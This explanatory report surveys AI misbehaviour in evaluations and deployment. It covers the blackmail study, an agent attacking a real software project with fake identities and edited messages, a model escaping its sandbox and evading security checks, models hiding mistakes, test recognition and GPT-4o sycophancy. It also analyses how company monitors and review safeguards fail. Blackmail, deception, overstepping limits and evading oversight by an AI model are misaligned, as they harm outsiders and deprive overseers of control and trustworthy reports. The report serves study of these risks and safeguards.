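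A single blackmail attempt proves that a model can attempt blackmail without being told to. The 96% rate is much less informative about ordinary use, because the number of harmful acts also depends on how often such situations arise.

Suppose a company's agent handles a million tasks a year, and ten of them involve both a threat to replace it and a secret about the person responsible. If the agent resorts to blackmail in 96% of those cases, it will blackmail someone about ten times a year. If 1,000 tasks involve both, it will do so about 960 times. The 96% comes from the staged test, but finding out how often such tasks occur requires studying real workplaces. The 96% also applies only to this version of the scenario, and small changes in wording could raise or lower it.

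A test with no failures is also hard to interpret. If a model behaves well in all of 300 runs, its true rate of harmful behaviour in those scenarios could still be about 1%, or 100 harmful acts in 10,000 similar tasks. The rate could be higher in untested scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise states in its alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

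### Were the scenarios too contrived?

Critics objected that the blackmail scenario left the model almost no options except to blackmail the executive or accept being replaced. The emails also put the threat and the affair close together, as a thriller might, so the model may have just continued the story the clues suggested. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared research on scheming AI with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argued that both fields relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to their subjects.

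Anthropic's researchers conceded that they had deliberately limited the models' options, that placing so much relevant information together might have affected the results, and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They replied that the study was meant to find a possible failure before it happened. Models from competing companies had chosen harmful actions that nobody requested, often after producing reasoning that identified the actions as unethical.

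The concession means the rates can't be used as forecasts, but they still show that the behaviour is possible. The lack of options is a more serious problem, because people also behave worse when every choice is bad. Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment partly addresses this problem. When the researchers let the judges decline to give a label, most Claude models usually did so. But Claude Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases, even though declining was easy and honest.

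Lynch and colleagues are equally cautious about the rates they report. They searched for scenarios in which models misbehaved and adjusted those scenarios by testing them on particular models, so another company's model may look safer only because nobody searched as hard for its weaknesses. In the labelling experiment, for instance, the conversations concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, topics that Claude models often treat as morally important. Models from other companies mislabelled these conversations much less often.

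They also describe a real event that resembles the blackmail scenario. An autonomous agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project and decide which changes to accept, rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It threatened his reputation, as the models had threatened the executive's, but over a rejected contribution rather than its own replacement.

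### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. Across 122 attempts, agents had to complete challenges such as retrieving protected data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do at their best. Both choices were common in such tests.

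On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. The team found that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software to reach the people or systems that use it. AISI stopped the tests within an hour.

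The agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent other people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer rejected the submission, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone outside the test.

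AISI then reviewed all 122 runs. In ten of them, it found 19 unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In one case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

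AISI gives several reasons for the incident, including the difficulty of the challenge and a mistake in the instructions that led the agent, in some runs, to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake recreated the feature of the blackmail scenario that critics had found most artificial, the lack of a legitimate option. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

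The instructions also did not tell the agent to leave outsiders alone. AISI had thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well, and it admits it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

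### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated "persona" and therefore part of the exercise. If it had attacked because of this false belief, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

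An agent that works for a long time periodically summarises what it has done, then continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. Starting from each edited summary, they let the model carry on with its task in some runs, and in others they asked it directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

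With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Correcting the facts changed its answers but did not stop the attack, so the false belief was probably not the main cause.

A direct order had more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of the 25 runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found a similar effect with an OpenAI model. They took the scenarios that had most often led to misconduct and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 26 of 50 to four of 49. Testers can easily include such a sentence, but they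 can't depend on it, because the model still took unauthorised actions in some runs.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in its answers. In 90% of its answers, for example, the model argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so poor reasoning ability does not explain the pattern. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion its task required rather than the one the evidence supported.

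Anthropic had reached a similar view in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task for this incident and three others in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October assessment called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

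Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a badly designed task may reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model attacked systems outside its test environment, and none of the ordinary models tested behaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused it in Mythos 5, which Anthropic had trained with more protection against cheating.

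### What the earlier tests had foreseen

The 2025 study had shown that a model might deceive or pressure a person who stood in the way of its goal, without being told to. It had also shown that a model might take an action it recognised as wrong. The incident differed from the study in other respects.

| | Blackmail scenario, 2025 | Attack on the software project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the behaviour | A threat of replacement and a conflict of goals | A difficult task |
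| The person under pressure | An executive who planned to replace the model | A stranger with no connection to the test |
| Other ways to succeed | Almost none | Available in some runs |
| Number of agents | One | Several, some of which used accounts left by another |
| When the model called the situation a test or simulation | It usually did not resort to blackmail | It continued the attack |

The first difference matters most because the models in the 2025 study had behaved well when there was no threat or conflict of goals. A tester who took that result as a general rule would have expected no trouble from an agent given an ordinary hacking challenge. The study showed that these two conditions could cause harmful behaviour, but it could not rule out other causes.

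More specific warnings existed by 2026. Anthropic says that earlier system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, had described both motivated reasoning and the willingness to do harm for a narrow task. The testers still relied on the model to stay within limits that nobody had spelled out. A risk scenario that combined the known tendencies with internet access and a nearly impossible task could have connected the warnings to this reliance on the model.

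### When models recognise a test

After the incident, AISI built a larger staged test with 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each challenge, earlier attempts have failed and the agent appears to have internet access. AISI recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
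| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 appear much safer, but the possibility that AISI was testing their conduct also came up much more often in their runs than in those of Mythos 5, where it came up in only 2%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

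A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, as Claude Opus 4 apparently did in the blackmail scenario. But if it concludes that its surroundings are fake, it may behave worse, because it has no reason to think anyone will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of its task.

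Researchers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the results are often inconclusive. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

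In the July incident, Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a simulation, which added another difficulty. Outside tests, too, models sometimes describe their surroundings as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined. They advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model described its surroundings as simulated, since it may do the same when they are real.

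Making a test more realistic helps only up to a point. AISI's original challenge was realistic partly because it used the real internet, but this also allowed a stranger to become a target. The simulated version can't hurt anyone, but AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model so often concluded that its environment wasn't real.

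## Whether an AI developer's safeguards work: people, processes and technology

UK AISI stopped its tests within an hour of noticing that Mythos 5 was attacking a real software project, but by then the agent had submitted its malicious code. A company that uses AI agents every day needs safeguards that work in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examines the safeguards of a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent.

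They were concerned with loss of control inside the company, where staff might be unable to check, undo or stop an agent's changes to software and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. An agent that writes code for its own developer may be able to change the systems that train, test or monitor it.

### Four questions about a safeguard

Suppose the company requires an engineer to approve every change the agent makes. Someone checking whether this rule works can ask four questions.

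| Question | What to check | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Whether the software blocks unapproved changes | The rule is in the staff handbook, but the software accepts any change |
| Is it designed for the hazard? | Whether a reviewer could recognise a harmful change | The agent spreads the harm over six changes that look innocent one by one |
| Does it operate as designed? | How long reviewers spend on each change | Engineers approve 300 lines of code in 40 seconds |
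| Would anyone notice if it stopped working? | Whether reviewers catch faulty changes that a colleague plants on purpose | Approvals keep arriving, so everything looks normal |

A document can establish that a company requires code review, but not that reviewers read the code carefully. The company's records may not help either, because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. A good way to tell them apart is to plant faults in the code and see whether reviewers catch them. The SaferAI researchers tested their reviewer in much the same way.

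### The company in the study

Carlucci and colleagues assumed that their company was reasonably careful. It protects its models against theft. Software monitors the agents' work, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. Engineers normally review the agents' code before it goes into use, and a person must approve most commands that are not on a permitted list. At least some agents work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach. Employees can report worrying behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether the company could lose control despite these safeguards.

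They decided against estimating probabilities step by step, as in the SaferAI models of cyberattacks, because there is no agreed list of the steps that lead to loss of control, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. They also rejected FMEA and fault trees, which they considered better at finding parts that fail than at finding harm from parts that interact. Instead, they used STPA, which Rismani and colleagues had applied to an image generator, and two other methods that were new to this subject.

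### Reading published frameworks as a design

Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) is for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst starts with a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will control what and how they will know what is happening. AI companies do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with system cards, risk reports and laws.

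The analyst then reviews the document one control at a time. For the rule on code review, the analyst would write down who approves a change, what that person knows about it, and who decides which changes need approval. If any of this is missing from the document, the analyst records a gap instead of guessing. The analyst also looks for responsibilities that nobody has and for controllers who need to coordinate but have no way to do so.

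In a second pass, the analyst compares what the plan requires with other evidence, such as research on how companies operate and whistleblowers' accounts. For each requirement, the analyst decides whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or is too limited for anyone outside the company to tell. Carlucci and colleagues say the company should disclose the missing information in every case where outsiders can't tell.

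Their first pass produced about 50 items about completeness and consistency. The frameworks were fairly detailed about the tools that enforce rules, such as access controls and sandboxes. Most of the open questions about these tools were about quantity, such as whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for an agent that acts in seconds, or whether there are enough reviewers for the amount of code. The frameworks contained much less about the people who write the rules and coordinate the work.

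### Processes: who may act, and how quickly

For four actions, the public documents named nobody to carry them out:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising the results every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

The missing name matters most when something goes wrong at an awkward time. If a monitoring engineer sees an agent behaving strangely on a Saturday night and does not know who may stop a training run that costs millions of dollars, she will probably start by messaging people to find out. The gap in risk assessment is also surprising because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, Californian law requires these assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for them.

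They also found that the documents gave someone the authority to expand a model's use, by letting staff work with it temporarily before an audit, but gave nobody similar authority to restrict it. At such a company, one manager could approve wider access, but withdrawing it could require a meeting.

The researchers used STPA to examine cases where the safety team shuts down an agent too late. The team might see the danger immediately but have to wait for permission to act, a delay that a better monitor would not fix. Or the warning might sit in a queue before it reaches the team. In both cases, every person and program does what the company intended, but the agent finishes the harmful task before the team stops it.

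### How ordinary work wears safeguards down

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) deals with harm that can develop when nothing has failed. Its name comes from resonance in physics, where small pushes that coincide can produce a large swing. The analyst lists the activities in a system and describes each one under up to six headings. For code review, these might be:

| Heading | In code review |
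|---|---|
| Input | A change that the agent has written |
| Output | An approval or a rejection |
| Precondition | Automatic tests have finished |
| Resource | The reviewer's attention |
| Control | The company's review rules |
| Time | The date of the next release |

The output of one activity is often the input, resource or control of another, so the analyst can draw the connections between them. The analyst then asks what happens if several activities vary at once, each within the range that people consider acceptable. For example, an engineer might give a slightly vague instruction while a reviewer is slightly rushed and the monitor covers slightly less than it should.

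Carlucci and colleagues drew a diagram of six activities. Engineers assign tasks, the agent writes code, the company checks and integrates the code, and a monitoring team examines the agent's work. The other two activities, providing computers and setting policies, form the background. The checking stage stood out because a single decision to accept or reject a change depends on information from four places.

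**People.** The agent usually submits an explanation with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to look for signs that it is correct instead of working out independently what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. One remedy would be to hide the explanation until the reviewer has written down what the change appears to do, though this would slow every review.

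Reviewers may also be short of time. A reviewer with three hours a day for reviews can spend 15 minutes on each of 12 changes, but only three minutes on each if agents increase the number to 60. Every change still gets an approval, as the company's rule requires, but the rule now provides much less protection.

**Technology.** Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring that took place after an agent's session ended, so a warning could arrive after the company had accepted the agent's code. Monitoring may also be less reliable after a model upgrade, because the monitor is adjusted to the old model's behavior. A company can upgrade the agent overnight, but adjusting the monitor to the new model may take weeks.

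The agent can also gradually change the standard by which people judge its work. It reads the company's existing code before writing more, and as its own code, tests and documentation accumulate, they become part of what reviewers and later agents regard as normal. If the agent habitually leaves out a certain security check, its tests may not cover that check either, and after a year a reviewer might think the omission is the company's usual practice.

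### When all the safeguards loosen together

Layered safeguards are supposed to make up for one another's weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues warn that the layers may weaken at the same time, because the same policies govern all of them and the same pressures affect everyone. This can happen through changes that each seem reasonable to the person making them. For example, engineers accumulate exceptions to the access rules, the monitoring team deletes alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers take on more work.

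Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one harmful change in ten. If they work independently, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each misses three in ten instead, 27 in 1,000 get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so tripling each safeguard's miss rate lets through 27 times as many harmful changes. If all three miss the same changes, for example because they all rely on the agent's explanation, as many as 300 in 1,000 get through.

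An inspector who visited once and confirmed that three safeguards existed would see no difference between these situations. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to report figures that change over time, such as how long it takes to act on an alert, how many changes each reviewer receives, and how many exceptions exist and how old they are. They suggest publishing only totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because some figures could help an attacker.

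### How far public documents can go

The researchers studied only public documents, so their findings describe what companies disclose. A company may well have someone who can pause a model without naming that person in its framework. OpenAI paused its work several times in 2026, so somebody there evidently had the authority. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they consider the omission a finding because outsiders can't check a responsibility that nobody has described. A company could easily close several of the 50 gaps by publishing a list of job titles.

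The limit is more serious for FRAM. Analysts should base a FRAM diagram on watching people work, but the one in this study shows how work is supposed to happen. The study's four patterns of decline are plausible, but it has no evidence of how often they occur, so the researchers did not rank the risks. They dropped two other patterns, one because the company's safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

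FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately works around a safeguard violates that assumption, and OpenAI had already seen an agent do this by the time the study appeared.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and a limited number of employees were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during this use the model often kept trying when a restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models had usually given up. Once, it left its sandbox and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. Another time, it evaded a security check while trying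 to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had revealed this behaviour. The tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and many of the safeguards judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable actions that led to an unacceptable result. The sandbox had been good enough for earlier models but was not designed for one that would spend an hour looking for a way out. This closely resembles the problem Carlucci and colleagues describe, in which a company changes the model before adjusting the safeguards.

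OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI found that the model retained its instructions less well as a task went on, and trained it to retain them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one of those, the model tried to stop every program it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. The rating may be fair for an action that affects a single machine, but OpenAI was judging its own safeguards and did not publish the share of bad actions they caught. It restored limited access and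 reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

### Hugging Face and the pauses

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models came to light in July 2026. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its models and on its most advanced training, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools, and a company with a good monitor can still miss incidents where the monitor isn't installed. The framework OpenAI published in May also covered internal use in only some cases.

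OpenAI interrupted its work repeatedly over the following months.

| When | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Employees' access to the long-running model |
| After the Hugging Face incident | Research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access |
| Announced on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models, while its largest planned run remained on hold |
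| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access |

The September pause came a month after OpenAI announced stronger barriers between its research and the internet. This timing shows why an announcement is poor evidence that a safeguard is operating. OpenAI had described the barriers as partly finished in August, so the new incident does not prove that their design was bad.

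Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models also hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on public websites and exchanged messages between supposedly separate training environments. The earliest of these incidents happened in October 2025. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI writes that it had observed all six in the previous six months. If both accounts are right, at least one incident went unnoticed for more than four months.

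Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected and that its controls had been insufficient. Many security experts emphasize the controls more, saying that basic precautions could have prevented many such incidents. If the main problem was the speed of progress, OpenAI needs better forecasts or slower development, but if it was basic security, the company could have fixed much of it without knowing anything about future models.

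### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If the alert is of the most serious kind, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

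This rule makes particular teams responsible for pausing, a provision Carlucci and colleagues had found missing from public frameworks. It also makes a pause the default when people are unsure. But if both steps take the full time allowed, an agent can continue for an hour, about as long as the long-running model took to get out of its sandbox.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees, and release. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Training takes place without a live internet connection, and OpenAI can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to do so. That doesn't include the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and give the order. However, the job stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached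 the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

These safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. After a few months without an incident, monitoring becomes an obvious place to save money. FRAM is meant to expose this kind of gradual loosening.

OpenAI also introduced a procedure for disclosing incidents. Any employee can report one and can appeal to senior leaders if managers decide against disclosing it. OpenAI plans to publish straightforward cases within six working days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer and usually involve other organisations, so the public may wait longest to hear about incidents that affect outsiders.

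### Safety cases

A company can write a safety case to show that its safeguards work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases.

The company begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence. For example, it might claim that no model in training can harm anyone outside the company. This could depend on smaller claims that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor will notice if it does, and that someone can stop it in time. The evidence might come from simulating attacks on the barriers, replaying past incidents, and holding unannounced drills in which staff have to stop a training job.

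A critic can then attack a particular part of the argument. The second claim is weaker if the monitor depends on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A critic could also ask when the company last repeated the simulated attacks, since a result from last year's model is poor evidence about this year's.

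A company using this method can still leave something out. Before July, OpenAI could have written a careful argument about the work it monitored without mentioning any unmonitored work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because models become more complex in unexpected ways and are harder to make safety arguments about than aircraft. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents, so a company that follows them has to consider more than the model.

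### Assessors inside the company

Someone other than the company should check such an argument, but outsiders have usually had limited access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR had more editorial independence in an earlier review of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR expected AI agents operating without permission to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

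An embedded assessor works inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which outside testing of a model can't reveal. The assessor could watch how reviewers actually approve code and supply the observations that Carlucci and colleagues lacked. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

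In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors the same access as employees. On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed |
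| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually specific terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides what they may see, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

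Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most important restriction, because both the Hugging Face incident and the long-running model's escape from its sandbox involved unreleased models. If Transluce finds a similar problem in an unreleased model, the committee will learn about it but the public won't.

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. He quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information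 or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, for example, Apollo could use this as a lead but couldn't publish it on the employee's word alone.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that nobody is in charge of pausing a model.

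Outside scrutiny has support among specialists. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures against large-scale risks. Three stood out for their perceived effectiveness: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. The survey records opinion, so it can help a regulator decide which measures to try first, but it can't show that any of them reduces harm. Two of the three take place before deployment, and OpenAI's long-running model showed unexpected behaviour after going through that stage.

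### Is limited deployment a test or a risk?

OpenAI concluded from the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It therefore recommends giving a few people access under close monitoring, learning from what goes wrong, and being ready to withdraw the model.

Limited deployment reveals more than testing partly because it gives the model more opportunities to do harm. If a model does something harmful in one session out of 1,000, a company that runs 200 tests has only an 18% chance of seeing it. If employees then use the model for 5,000 sessions, the company will almost certainly see it, but should also expect about five harmful sessions.

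Some of that harm may be impossible to undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its long-running model had posted in public, but other people had already seen the method it described for training small language models faster, and several used it to set records. That method was harmless, but withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained private data.

A company can't avoid the risk by testing for longer, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. That argument depends on the safeguards working,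 but Claude models had also broken into real systems during tests.

OpenAI has strong evidence that tests before deployment miss problems, but much less evidence that a limited deployment is a safe way to find them, since a serious but rare failure may not occur within a few weeks. A company can lower the risk by first letting a model work where mistakes can be undone, with copies of real data and no internet connection, though the results will be less realistic.

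## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A limited release reveals a problem only if the company measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update on a small number of users of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Those users liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered and agreed with users too much, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

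OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the checks and the decision to launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, and their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, differs from OpenAI's account on one important point.

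### What changed in training

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, rating the model's responses using several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Whether training rewards flattery depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 9 out of 10 for correctness and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If correctness counts for 70% of the total and approval for 30%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.2. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering.

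The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's responses. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### What the checks showed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, became the April update.

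| Check | What it involved | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Some users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with other users' | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
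| Spot checks | Experts talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

The two accounts differ over what the experts reported. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody recorded the discussion as a formal test finding.

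The update had good scores, but some testers had a bad feeling about it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. The company launched it because users had responded positively, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

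The earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not return to an even older version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A company that compares each update only with the previous one can miss a fault that grows slightly with each update.

### A known risk without a test

Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found larger language models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues then studied the behaviour in five AI assistants. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues traced it to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes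 how its models should behave, discouraged it.

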